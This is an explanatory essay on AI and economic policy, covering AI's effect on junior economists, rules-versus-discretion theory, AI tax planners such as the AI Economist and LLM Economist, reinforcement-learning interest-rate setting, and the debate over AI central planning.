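Furman acknowledges that the training matters. He writes that "I would not be the person I am today" without his first CEA job and the mentoring that came with it. But he argues that a job's value to the person doing it has no bearing on whether AI can do the work, and that unrealistic denials get in the way of facing the problem. According to 凤凰网, he worries about where future talent will come from, but still can't defend jobs where AI could do most of the work, even though the same reasoning would have eliminated his own.

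He is right that the CEA's junior posts can't be defended by pretending the work needs a person, but a government can pay for them as training. The American government already does this for doctors by helping to fund hospital residencies. The posts would then need a budget that didn't depend on how many memos the economists in them produced.

Sahm accepts several parts of Furman's case. She says the CEA has always been small and short of time, and that hurry leads to mistakes, including one of her own that still bothers her. Outsiders tend to read CEA errors as political spin, so she would welcome an extra check by AI. She also agrees that having junior staff supervise AI all day would waste talent and public money. But she thinks that depends on how the job is designed, and she wants to improve the CEA rather than shrink it.

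Neale Mahoney, an economist at Stanford, takes a similar view. He says it is up to older economists "to build organizations where people and AI complement each other" and to prepare younger ones for better AI. This is more a goal than a plan, and people and AI may not go on complementing each other. In Fourie's model in *AI and the Research Team*, better AI has opposing effects on the size of a team. It makes research cheaper, so the team takes on more projects, but it also does more of each project. As AI improves, the team can grow for a while and then shrink, but it never starts growing again. Mulligan's federal offices, which needed more economists after they adopted AI, may still be in the period of growth, and Furman may be describing the later decline. If so, extra work will eventually stop being a reason for an office to keep its junior economists, and it will have reason to keep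 them only if it values them as trainees or as people who object.

Scott Wallsten, the economist who studied how often papers thank research assistants, used AI to finish a hundred-page study of rural broadband subsidies in two weeks, for a few hundred dollars. In *AI Can Produce Research. Who Will Produce Researchers?*, Wallsten (2026) writes that the same work would once have taken him a year and several assistants, who would have learned how to do research by helping. He warns against confusing the cost of using expertise with the cost of creating it, since someone still has to recognise when a persuasive result rests on a misleading comparison. But he also thinks AI could improve research apprenticeships.

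At a Stanford panel that Mahoney moderated, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson advised young workers to use AI to learn as well as to automate. SIEPR, the university's economic policy institute, reports his finding that employment is falling among workers who use AI to automate tasks and growing among those who use it to learn new skills. The two groups may differ in other ways, so how they use AI may not be the cause, but an office could still build learning with AI into the job. A junior economist asked about the minimum wage could choose her own comparison towns and estimate the effect before seeing the AI's estimate, then explain to a senior economist why the two differ. That would take days longer than using the AI's answer, and the office would have to accept the extra time as part of her training.

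## The case for letting AI set taxes and interest rates

Furman and his critics disagree about who should advise the president, but they all leave the decisions to people. Economists were arguing that people should give up some of those decisions long before anyone could hand them to an AI system. Their debate, which they call "rules versus discretion," is about whether a policymaker should follow a rule set in advance or judge each case as it comes.

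### Why bind a policymaker at all

Around 1960 Milton Friedman proposed that a central bank should increase the money supply by a fixed percentage every year, between 3 and 5, regardless of economic conditions. He didn't think this was ideal, but changes in the money supply took effect after long and unpredictable delays, so a bank that tried to fight a recession could easily add to the next boom. The American and British authorities tried targeting money growth around 1980, but gave up within a few years because the link between money and spending proved too loose.

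In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a reason for binding even a policymaker with perfect forecasts and good intentions. Suppose a central bank aims for 2 per cent inflation and also wants output 2 per cent above its sustainable level, to create more jobs. Workers and firms sign wage contracts at the start of the year, based on the inflation they expect. Each percentage point of inflation above what they expected makes labour cheaper in real terms and raises output by 1 per cent. The bank's loss is the square of its miss on inflation plus the square of its miss on output.

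The bank promises 2 per cent inflation, and everyone believes it. If it keeps the promise, it misses only its output goal, by two points, for a loss of 4 (each miss is squared). If it lets inflation reach 3 per cent instead, output rises by 1 per cent, the bank misses each goal by one point, and the loss is only 2, so it breaks its promise. But workers and firms can work this out too, and the next year they agree on higher wages. This continues until they expect 4 per cent inflation, when another surprise would add more to the loss from inflation than it took off the loss from output. Inflation then stays at 4 per cent, output is no higher than before, and the loss is 8, twice what it would have been if the bank had been unable to break its promise.

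As a remedy, Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker gives misses on output half as much weight as the public does, inflation in the example settles at 3 per cent, and the loss, still measured by the public's weights, falls to 5. A banker who ignored output would reduce the loss to 4. But the example leaves out shocks such as oil price rises and failed harvests. If one of these pushed up prices, a banker who ignored output would keep inflation at 2 per cent however many people lost their jobs. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker is stricter on inflation than the public but still cares about output.

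An AI policymaker would have some advantage over Rogoff's banker, because an engineer can set its weight on output to exactly one half, whereas a government can only guess how strict an appointee will be. The advantage is smaller than it seems. An AI trained to minimise the public's own loss, and free to choose afresh each year, would break the promise just as the human bank did, because the incentive to break it comes from the loss function and not from weakness of character. A stricter weight would last only until somebody retrained the system. A government that wanted a boom before an election could order the retraining unless a law stopped it, and many countries already have laws of that kind to protect human central bankers.

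### The Taylor rule and what AI would add

Friedman's rule ignored events, but a rule can also respond to them. In 1993 the American economist John Taylor showed that a short formula matched the Federal Reserve's recent decisions well:

i = r + π + 0.5 × (π − 2) + 0.5 × y

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation, 2 is the inflation target and y is the output gap. The term r is the interest rate, after inflation, that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy, which Taylor took to be 2 per cent. If inflation is 3 per cent and output is 1 per cent below trend, the rule gives 2 + 3 + 0.5 − 0.5, or 5 per cent. If inflation then rises to 4 per cent, the rule gives 6.5 per cent. Because the interest rate rises by more than inflation, borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms, which slows price rises.

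Anyone can check whether a central bank is following the rule, and a firm can use it to predict next year's rate. But nobody can observe r or y directly. If statisticians later decide that output was really 1 per cent above trend, the rule should have given 6 per cent. Partly for that reason, central banks consult formulas like this one but don't bind themselves to any.

The argument for an AI policymaker is that it could improve on both a fixed formula and a committee. The Taylor rule uses two measures of the economy, while a trained system could use thousands, from card payments to job adverts, and could learn that a rate cut works differently in a slump than in a boom. It would not have to win elections, and it could act on the day the data arrived, while the Fed's rate-setting committee schedules eight meetings a year and legislatures rarely change income tax more than once a year.

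AI's speed and freedom from elections matter more for taxes than for interest rates. A rate change takes a year or more to have its full effect on inflation, so moving three weeks sooner gains little, and central bankers don't stand for election. Legislatures act more slowly than central banks, and they cut taxes before elections. But voters expect a say in who pays, so AI would help most with the decisions that are hardest to take away from elected politicians.

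The new case also fits poorly with the old one, because Kydland and Prescott wanted policy that people could predict and rely on, and a trained AI system is harder to predict than a formula, as the minimum wage example showed. A more modest proposal is to delegate the design of the policy but not the decision. AI would help find a better rule, which people would then publish and follow.

### A formula for the top tax rate

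Economists have something like a Taylor rule for taxes too. Emmanuel Saez, an economist at Berkeley, derived a formula for the tax rate on the highest incomes in 2001, and ten years later he and Peter Diamond used it to argue for much higher rates in the United States. It is:

top rate = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

The rate applies to every dollar that a person earns above some threshold. The symbols mean the following:

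- g is how much the government values an extra dollar for a top earner, compared with an extra dollar for the average person. If g is 0, it cares about top earners' income only as a source of revenue.
- a measures how far top incomes stretch beyond the threshold. It is the average income of the people above the threshold, divided by the amount by which that average exceeds it. If the threshold is $500,000 and the average is $1.5 million, a is 1.5.
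- e, the elasticity, is the percentage by which top earners' reported income rises when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by 1 per cent.

With g at 0 and a at 1.5, the top rate is about 73 per cent if the elasticity is 0.25 and 57 per cent if it is 0.5.

At a top rate of about 73 per cent, a further increase would raise no more money. Suppose someone earns the average of $1.5 million and the government raises the rate from there by one point. If nothing else changed, it would collect an extra $10,000 on the $1 million above the threshold. But the share this person keeps of each extra dollar falls from about 27 cents to 26, a drop of 3.7 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.25, their reported income falls by 0.9 per cent, or $13,750, and the government loses $10,000 in tax on that income, which cancels the gain. At a rate of 50 per cent, the same one-point increase leaves the government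 $6,250 better off, so the rate should be higher.

Better analysis could determine the elasticity, which is a fact about people, but not g, which is a value judgement and can matter just as much. If the elasticity is 0.25 but the government thinks a dollar for a top earner is worth half as much as a dollar for the average person, the formula again gives 57 per cent. Two ministers could therefore agree on the rate while disagreeing about both the elasticity and g.

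The formula also relies on a simplification, that one person's response to a tax doesn't change what anyone else earns.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to do without that simplification, though it is now of historical interest. The team, at the software company Salesforce, built a small simulated economy and let an AI planner find its own tax rates. Four workers move around a grid and collect wood and stone, which they can sell to one another or use to build houses for coins. Some earn much more per house than others. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner sets rates for seven income brackets, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

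The workers and the planner both learn through reinforcement learning, and neither starts with any knowledge of economics. The workers learn to get the most coins for the least effort under the given tax rates, while the planner learns which rates lead to good results once the workers have adapted. Training both at once is unstable because high, erratic taxes early on can make even sensible work seem pointless, and the planner then learns from workers who make poor choices. So the researchers trained the workers without taxes first, then gradually raised the maximum rate from 10 to 100 per cent while the planner learned.

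The planner's objective function was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality is one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. Under this objective, a 10 per cent fall in productivity is worth accepting if equality rises by more than about 11 per cent. Someone who cared more about growth would reject that trade, so choosing this objective involves the same kind of judgement as choosing λ in a central bank's loss function.

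By this measure the planner did well. It raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent compared with no taxes, and its combined score was 16 per cent higher than that of Saez's formula, which came second. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a revised version of the paper, reported a smaller gain over the formula, of 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten. The revised test was stricter for the planner because the researchers gave the formula whichever elasticity made it perform best. In 2020 they had estimated the elasticity from the simulated data, as a finance ministry would have to.

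That value was about 3, while an ordinary estimate from the data was 0.87. In the top-rate example above, the difference would move the rate from 43 per cent to 18. Much of the gap arises because the workers affect one another, which the formula doesn't take into account. When the planner taxes the best builder more heavily, the builder buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the poorest workers lose income even though the higher rate doesn't apply to them. In a simpler economy where the workers don't interact, the planner arrived at almost the same rates as the formula, and Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) repeated that finding in the version published in *Science Advances*. This agreement suggests that the planner wasn't just exploiting a bug.

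The workers also learned to avoid tax, though nobody had programmed them to. High earners began to alternate between years of high and low income. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins and 20 per cent above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, but one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 70. This happened under both the planner's rates and Saez's, because both taxed some higher bands of income at lower rates. It did not happen under a version of the American federal schedule, where rates only rise with income. The planner kept its lead despite the avoidance. Perhaps the most practical use of the method is to show legislatures such loopholes before they pass a tax schedule.

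Zheng and colleagues then tried a fixed version of the planner's schedule on people recruited online and paid according to their results. The AI's rates only roughly tied with Saez's on equality times productivity, though they did better on a measure that gives more weight to the poorest players. Unlike the simulated workers, some players blocked others from reaching wood and stone, or trapped them in corners. The researchers also had to switch off trade because they couldn't design a trading screen that people found usable. Trade was one of the ways the planner's rates had outperformed the formula, so the comparison was incomplete.

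The 2021 version says the results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". A follow-up from the same project, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), gives a similar warning.

### Tax planners built on language models

The planner in the AI Economist needed hundreds of millions of training steps because it began with no knowledge. An LLM has already been trained on a great deal of text about taxes and how people feel about them. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used LLMs for both the planner and every taxpayer.

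The main experiments use up to 100 simulated workers. Their skill levels match American census data, and each has a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old founder of a technology company who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. The workers choose how many hours to work. Once per tax year, the planner can move each of seven bracket rates by up to 20 percentage points. Its prompt lists the best rates so far and their scores, so it improves without changes to the underlying model. The score is the sum of the workers' wellbeing, with more weight on those with low incomes. A worker's wellbeing depends on income and hours, with a penalty if the LLM playing that worker says it is dissatisfied with the taxes.

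According to the paper's abstract, the planner did better than Saez's approach, but the detailed results show the reverse. The planner's rates scored 93 per cent above the actual American ones, while the Saez benchmark scored 114 per cent above them. Karten and colleagues found that benchmark by making small changes to the planner's own answer and keeping the best, which gave it an advantage. Neither percentage means that people were about twice as well off, because a wellbeing score has no natural zero. A safer conclusion is that, by this measure, an LLM with no special training achieved most of the benchmark's improvement over the actual rates.

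Karten and colleagues also let the workers vote the planner out. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and left the third about 25 per cent worse off. With 100 workers, the workers replaced the planner almost every year, and some of the new planners found better taxes than the fixed planner had.

The paper lists several limits of its simulation. Workers never gain or lose skills, and they adjust their hours immediately. The simulation covers only American tax brackets, the main tests include at most 100 people, and nearly all of it runs on one small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Replacing that model with GPT-4o raised the score from 90 to 98 per cent of the maximum. Today's models would probably be even better at finding good tax rates, but that wouldn't show whether a real founder works fewer hours when taxes rise.

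*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 50 households over 120 simulated months. Each month the households decide how willing they are to work and how much to spend, and every quarter they review their past choices. The planner, which sees everyone's income and wealth, did no better than the American tax schedule or Saez's formula for the first 40 months, but it then pulled ahead on equality times productivity and finished with the highest score. The paper has no list of limitations, but it reports that inflation ran at about 8 per cent, four times the ECB's target, and that Saez's formula controlled inflation better.

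The planner's instructions give it the figures for equality and productivity, then tell it to build whatever society it considers best, with "total freedom" over the rates. Nobody chose how much weight to put on equality, so the weight came from the model's training. The results suggest that the model leans towards equality, which only some voters would like, and a different model might lean another way.

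The two simulations also give opposite results on whether taxes reduce production. In the AI Economist, the economy without taxes always produced the most, but in TaxAgent it had the lowest productivity of the four systems, with unemployment above 10 per cent. TaxAgent measures productivity by households' wealth rather than their income, which may explain part of the difference. Both papers still report that their planner beat the alternatives.

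### Letting people vote on the rules

Researchers or an LLM chose the aims of all these planners. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to get the aim from the people affected. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), they trained an AI to design a way of sharing money that players would vote for.

Four people play a ten-round game. In each round one player gets 10 coins and the other three get the same smaller number, such as 2. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a referee shares it out.

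Suppose the rich player puts in 5 coins and the others put in both of theirs, so the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. An equal split gives everyone 4.4, but it tempts people to keep their own coins and share in what the others contribute, since they get back only 0.4 for each coin they put in. A libertarian rule pays people in proportion to the coins they contributed, so the rich player gets 8, the others get 3.2 each, and the inequality persists. A rule that Koster and colleagues call liberal egalitarian pays people according to the share of their own coins that they gave, so the rich player gets about 2.5 and the others about 5 each. This rewards the poorer players' effort, but the rich player gets back only about half of what they put in and will probably stop contributing.

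To find a better rule, the researchers recorded thousands of games and trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. The AI tested rules on these simulated players and learned which rules won votes. New groups of people then played under the AI's rule and under a rival rule, and voted on which to use in a final set of rounds, with real money at stake.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
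|---|---|
| Equal split | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A rule from an AI trained on purely self-interested players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The human referees were former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. The AI's narrowest win was over the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, the AI received 47.4 per cent of the vote, which is too close to half to tell which option voters preferred.

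The winning rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one but returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins. The rule from the AI that trained on self-interested players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. But the rich player soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players ended up with less. An AI that learned from records of real people avoided this mistake.

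Votes are a more legitimate source of aims than a researcher's formula, but Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority could use such a system against a minority. The players also had an advantage over real voters because they played under two tax systems for ten rounds each before choosing. The researchers reject "AI government" outright. They see their method as a way to design policies, and elected people would then decide whether to adopt them.

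### Interest rates set by reinforcement learning

Central banks already state their aims in numbers, so training a system to set interest rates is in some ways easier than training one to set taxes. In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, a discussion paper from Germany's central bank, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) used American data from 1987 to 2007 to estimate how inflation and the output gap respond to interest rates and to their own past values. They used these estimates to build a simulated economy in which a program set the rate each quarter. Its reward was based on the standard central bank loss function, with a 2 per cent inflation target. They then replayed the two decades with the program's rules in place of the Fed's decisions.

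One version of the program learned a simple rule that, like Taylor's, multiplies inflation and the output gap by fixed numbers. This rule reduced the central bank's loss by over 35 per cent. A neural network that could respond in more complicated ways reduced it by over 43 per cent. Both did better than the standard rules and the Fed's actual rates.

The comparison is unfair to the Fed. The program was trained and tested in the same simulated economy, and it used revised figures that officials didn't have at the time. The Fed was also scored against goals it hadn't adopted. Hinterlang and Tänzer gave the output gap the same weight as inflation, but they note that equal weights on inflation and unemployment, which may be closer to the Fed's legal mandate, would imply a weight on the output gap only a quarter as large.

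More seriously, they assume that the economy's equations stay the same when the policy changes, which is what the Lucas critique warns against. They acknowledge this, and they tested the simple rules in 11 other models of the kind that central banks use, where the rules generally kept the economy steadier than the standard ones did. They did not test the neural network this way, so its extra gain is less certain. The simple rule delivers about four-fifths of the improvement and is short enough to print on a card. On this evidence, a central bank could get most of the benefit by using AI to find a rule and leaving its committee in charge of the interest rate.

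Flak (2025), in *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy*, trained a neural network in a richer simulation, where the public's expectations of inflation can drift and interest rates can't go below zero. The network reduced losses by 10 to 50 per cent compared with Taylor rules, depending on the setting. It also tracked the Fed's past decisions more closely than Taylor's original rule does, with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.77. Without being instructed to, it kept interest rates higher on average than Taylor's rule and held output slightly below its potential, perhaps to guard against sudden inflation. In a real economy, some people would lose their jobs under that policy, and a committee that chose it would have to explain why. Flak hopes that central banks will one day use such a system as one input among several.

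A more recent Stanford study is less encouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025) compared nine learning methods using American data from 1955 to 2025. The best method, one of the simplest, scored −615 on average, against −683 for the Taylor rule (scores closer to zero are better). That lead is small compared with the variation between runs, with a standard deviation of about 310 for the best method and 500 for the Taylor rule. Most of the other methods in the published ranking did worse than the Taylor rule. Wang and colleagues conclude that current methods are "not yet ready to directly guide monetary policy".

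The most telling result may be the score for never changing the interest rate, which was −715. A central bank that leaves the rate unchanged for up to 20 years scores only about 5 per cent worse than one that follows the Taylor rule, so the rate has little effect in that simulated economy. This makes the simulation a poor test of which method sets rates best.

None of these simulations includes people who anticipate the central bank's decisions and act before it does, as workers and firms do in Kydland and Prescott's argument. Flak recalls their conclusion that engineering methods for steering a system can't plan an economy whose people form rational expectations. The reply is that reinforcement learning has since beaten expert chess and Go players, who also anticipate and adapt. But Flak leaves such people out of the simulation and names adding them as the main task for future work. At the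 Bank of England, Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025) have started with the public instead of the central bank. *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* uses the method to represent people who reason imperfectly, and in an earlier version a household learned how much to work, spend and save. A closer test of Kydland and Prescott's argument would train the central bank and the households together, as Zheng and colleagues did with their tax planner and its workers.

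## The dispute over an AI planner in place of markets

The AI systems that set taxes and interest rates in these experiments leave firms and households to decide what to make and buy. An AI planner would take over many of those decisions. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether any planner could do this well. The socialist calculation debate, as they call it, began when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises attacked the ideas of Otto Neurath, who had started to introduce a planned economy in Bavaria after the First World War. Mises argued that a state that owned all the mines and machines would have no market prices for them, so it couldn't tell whether a new railway was worth the steel that went into it.

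### Lange's equations

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in the 1930s that a planner could find the right prices by trial and error. Suppose that at a price of p dollars a tonne, a country's factories want 200 − p tonnes of steel and its mills will make p tonnes. The planner doesn't know either formula, so it starts by trying a price of $80. The factories ask for 120 tonnes but the mills offer only 80, so the planner raises the price. At $110, the factories want 90 tonnes and the mills offer 110, so it lowers the price. It keeps adjusting until it reaches $100, where the factories want 100 tonnes and the mills offer the same amount.

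Lange needed this method because his opponents doubted that anyone could solve the equations directly. A real economy has at least thousands of them, and they all depend on one another. For example, the price of steel affects the price of cars and lorries. In an essay published in 1967, two years after his death, Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as an old-fashioned computing device, and a poor one, because it is slow, it overshoots, and its price swings make some people poorer.

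He didn't want to abolish markets, though. He expected shops to keep selling consumer goods at market prices, and he thought some problems would remain too big for any computer. He thought computers would be most useful for planning long-term investment, because today's prices contain little information about the conditions that a new industry will create.

Lange was right that computers would get fast enough to solve very large sets of equations. But somebody first has to tell the computer that the factories want 200 − p tonnes. Under trial and error, the planner didn't need that formula, because the factories said how much they wanted at each price the planner tried. A faster computer doesn't make the formula any easier to collect.

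### Parson's Max

In *Max* (2020), Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, examines what a planner could do with unlimited computing power. He imagines an AI called Max that can do any calculation the economy requires, instantly and for free, but he doesn't assume that Max has all the data. Max directs production, but people still choose what to buy, partly because that freedom matters and partly because their purchases show Max what they want. Goods are still scarce, so money and prices remain. Some people still work, and firms still exist, with managers who have their own interests.

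Parson considers three ways that Max could run such an economy:

- **Quantity Max** tells every firm which inputs it will receive and how much to produce.
- **Price Max** sets every price and lets firms decide what to do.
- **Pigovian Max** lets buyers and sellers agree on a price, then adds a tax or subsidy. The name comes from Arthur Pigou, a British economist who proposed taxing activities that harm other people.

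He rejects Quantity Max even if it had unlimited computing power. Managers have information about their firms that Max lacks, and they can use it to cut quality, skim off materials or mistreat workers. Max could give them more detailed orders, but then there would be little point in having managers. Price Max reduces the problem, because a manager who saves materials adds to the firm's profit. But to set prices, Max has to gather data on every resource, production method and preference, and if it succeeds, most of its prices will be close to those a market would have reached.

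That leaves Pigovian Max, which Parson prefers. Suppose a bag of fertiliser costs $40. On a farm beside a river, the run-off from each bag does $15 of damage to a fishery downstream, while on a farm in dry hills it does $1. Pigovian Max would charge the first farmer $55 a bag and the second $41, whereas an ordinary fertiliser tax would add the same amount to both prices. Max would also take away the extra profits firms earn from monopoly power.

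Max might even collect taxes without discouraging any trade. If a buyer would pay up to $50 for a lamp and the seller would accept $30, Max could tax the sale $5 and leave both better off. A flat tax of $5 on every lamp would stop the sale to someone who would pay only $32, but Max could tax that sale $1 instead. This requires knowing the most each buyer would pay and the least each seller would accept, which people have good reason to hide. Parson also warns that a system with this much information about individuals could raise prices for people whose religion or private habits the authorities dislike.

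He concludes that AI planning is plausible but could do either good or harm, depending on details that a thought experiment can't settle. His proposal started as what he calls an extreme speculation and ended up closer to a reform of capitalism. Even with free and unlimited computing, the best planner he could design lets the market set prices first and then corrects them, which makes it harder to argue that AI should replace markets.

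Parson acknowledges that data is the weakest part of the case. He points out that companies such as Amazon already run huge operations by algorithm, which suggests that the data on production exists. But Amazon buys from suppliers and sells to customers who can go elsewhere, so its algorithms work with market prices. Some skills are also hard to describe, even for the people who have them. Parson assumes that better sensors, disclosure rules and penalties for lying would keep the problem manageable, though he calls this "a contestable assumption".

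### Hayek and knowledge that appears only when people act

The most influential argument against such an assumption comes from *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945). Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, accepted that if one mind had all the relevant information about resources and preferences, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But he argued that no one mind ever has all this information. Much of the useful information in an economy concerns a particular time and place, such as the fact that a machine is standing idle or that a ship is about to sail half empty. Only the people on the spot know these things, and the information is often soon out of date.

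Prices let other people act on such knowledge without having it themselves. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without needing to know why. A central planner would have to rely on statistics instead. To compile them, officials lump together things that differ in location and quality, and so lose the details that a particular decision may depend on.

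AI has weakened this part of the argument. Planners in 1945 needed statistics because no office could read every invoice in the country. An AI system can read invoices, photographs and sensor records without first reducing them to totals. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI also captures know-how that people used to carry in their heads, which lets others use it from far away. In a column reprinted in the Khaleej Times as *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work*, MIT economist Daron Acemoglu takes Hayek to imply that even an all-powerful LLM couldn't deal with dispersed knowledge. That claim now seems too strong for knowledge that an invoice or a camera can record.

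But Hayek also wrote that goods keep flowing because people make new decisions every day, in response to circumstances nobody knew about the day before. Some of the knowledge a planner needs therefore doesn't exist until somebody has to make a decision.

Suppose a driver is heading home with a half-empty lorry. A sensor can detect the empty space, but not whether she would go 40 minutes out of her way for $60, because she hasn't thought about it. Even she doesn't know her price until a shipper makes an offer and she considers the traffic, how tired she is and her daughter's birthday party. She turns down $60 and accepts $90.

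An AI system that had seen a million such answers might predict hers to within $10. But those answers exist only because drivers were free to refuse and shippers were spending their own money. If a planner assigned the loads, drivers would stop giving answers, and the planner's predictions would get worse as roads, fuel costs and habits changed. More computing power would extract more from the old answers but wouldn't produce new ones. The planner could keep making offers to drivers, but then it would be running a market in lorry space.

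New products raise the same difficulty, since people can't report how much they want something they have never imagined. Parson suggests that Max could encourage firms to try small variations and watch what sells, and could do its own research to find larger improvements. AI may be very good at this. But if one planner controls all investment, an inventor it rejects can't turn to other investors, as they could in a market.

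### Tabarrok and an economy full of AI

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, makes a case against AI planning that doesn't depend on hidden knowledge. In *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy* (Marginal Revolution, 2018), he grants for the sake of argument that today's computers could run a small economy of 1800. He thinks a modern economy is different because firms and individuals use AI too, and the planner has to take their decisions into account. On his view, improvements in AI make the economy harder to plan even as they make the planner more capable.

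Suppose two firms make parts that have to fit together, and each can offer ten versions, so the planner has 100 combinations to compare. AI then makes the firms and the planner a hundred times more productive. Each firm can now offer 1,000 versions, which makes a million combinations. The planner can compare a hundred times as many as before, but there are 10,000 times as many to compare, so it falls behind.

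Tabarrok's premise is much more clearly true in 2026 than it was in 2018, since firms now use AI for tasks ranging from writing software to managing stock. It is less clear that his conclusion follows. One of the blog's readers replied that you can guess what someone wants for lunch without being as clever as they are. A planner could likewise use a rough model of what each firm's AI will do, and skip most of the million combinations.

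Another reader answered with an example about copper and silver, given here with added numbers. A thousand workshops can make a part from either metal. The planner's rough model shows no difference between them, so it supplies enough of each for 500 workshops. But making the part from copper leaves scrap worth a few cents. Every workshop's AI notices this, and all 1,000 ask for copper. The planner rations copper, so they all ask for silver. The planner then has to predict how they will react to its own reactions.

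The first reader pointed out that under real central planning, workshops must use the metal they receive, which loses the economy a few cents per workshop. That loss is small enough to accept here, but when a rough model leaves out something large, a planner that ignores workshops' requests won't discover the error.

Tabarrok also sets a very high standard when he denies that AI could "perfectly organize" a modern economy. Markets don't do that either, and a planner would only have to outperform them. His argument is best read as a warning that more computing power won't help a planner much if everyone else gets more of it too. It would be much weaker if the planner had far more computing power than the rest of the economy combined, perhaps because the government had banned private AI. Otherwise the planner would face opponents that learn, much as the simulated workers in the AI Economist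 learned to avoid tax.

### Fernández-Villaverde on scarce data and changing economies

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, uses machine learning in his own research and expects it to be very helpful to policymakers, but he objects to the idea that it could replace them or markets. His paper *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes three barriers to replacing markets with machine learning, starting with the least serious.

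The least serious barrier is a lack of data. In a 2021 essay for Public Discourse, he counted 298 reliable quarterly observations of American output, starting in 1947. There would now be about 319. By his rule of thumb in the 2020 paper, a complex neural network needs about ten million examples, though 100,000 may be enough with careful design. At four observations a year, the United States would need roughly 25,000 years to reach 100,000. Older observations also become less useful as the economy changes, and economists who study the effects of interest rates often leave out everything before the early 1980s.

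This argument is weaker now in one respect, because today's systems don't have to learn economics from 319 numbers. An LLM has already learned from text about many countries and centuries, and a system trained by reinforcement learning can generate its own data in a simulation. But that text still describes only a dozen American recessions since 1947, a simulation contains only what its builders put into it, and more computing power can't add to the historical record. The shortage of data matters more for setting interest rates than for planning production, where every invoice is an observation.

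The next barrier is the Lucas critique, which holds that data gathered under one set of rules may not predict how people will behave under another. Fernández-Villaverde gives the example of an airline that changed its rules for free upgrades, which made past ticket sales a poor guide to who would still pay for business class.

In 2020 he could fairly say that machine learning alone didn't provide the economic model needed to predict such a response. AI systems can now write such models, which lowers this barrier. But often the only way to check a model is to try the policy. An airline can do that occasionally, but a central bank can't raise interest rates just to test a model.

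### Why a planner has to worry about lying

The third barrier, which Fernández-Villaverde considers the hardest to overcome, is that people who have the information a planner needs may gain by hiding it. He sees this every year when his department decides who will teach what. With about 32 professors, the calculation takes a couple of hours in Excel. He wouldn't much mind teaching a large class on a new subject, but he would get no extra pay for it, so he asks for a small class on an old one. A better computer would only match courses more efficiently to what the professors pretend to want.

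Factories can profit by misreporting their costs to an AI planner. For example, a planner might need 100 units of a part that factory A can make for $6 each and factory B for $8. The planner asks both for their costs, gives the order to whichever reports less, and pays the cost it reported. If both tell the truth, A receives $600, which just covers its costs. If A reports $7.99 instead, it still gets the order but receives $799, a profit of $199.

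The planner has picked the right factory, but it is now using a production cost of almost $8 for the part. If a new pump is worth building only when the part costs less than $7, the planner will wrongly cancel the pump. It may also pick the wrong factory next time. If B finds a way to make the part for $7 and reports that, while A still reports $7.99, B gets the order and the country spends $700 on work that A could have done for $600. More computing power would not help, because comparing the two reported costs is already easy.

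The planner can fix this by changing the payment. The factory that reports the lower cost still gets the order, but the planner pays it the cost that the other factory reported. Economists call this a second-price auction. If both factories tell the truth, A receives $8 a unit and makes a profit of $200. A would still receive $8 a unit if it reported $7.99, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. If it reported $9, it would lose the order. B could win by reporting $5, but it would receive $6 a unit for parts that cost it $8, and lose $200. Each factory does best by telling the truth, whatever the other one reports, as long as they don't conspire.

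The planner now knows what the part really costs, but it pays $800, a dollar more than it paid when A lied. To learn the real cost, it had to rebuild a market in which two sellers compete, their competition sets the price and the winner keeps the profit.

The planner also has to resist using what it has learned. Suppose that the next year it remembers A's true cost and offers $6.01 a unit. A's profit falls from $200 to $1. If A expects this, it will report $7.99 in the first year to hide its true cost, which costs it nothing under the auction's rules. The planner therefore does better if it can't break a promise not to use the information, just as a central bank does better if it can't break a promise of low inflation. Soviet planners had a similar problem. A manager who beat his target usually got a higher one the next year, so managers learned not to beat it by much.

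An AI planner might instead catch the lie. Parson would let Max compel firms to hand over data, and he thinks machine sensors and internal accounts would be hard to fake. An AI system could check A's invoices, wages and electricity use, and would probably notice that the part doesn't cost $7.99. More computing power does weaken Fernández-Villaverde's argument here, and AI has made this kind of checking much cheaper since he wrote.

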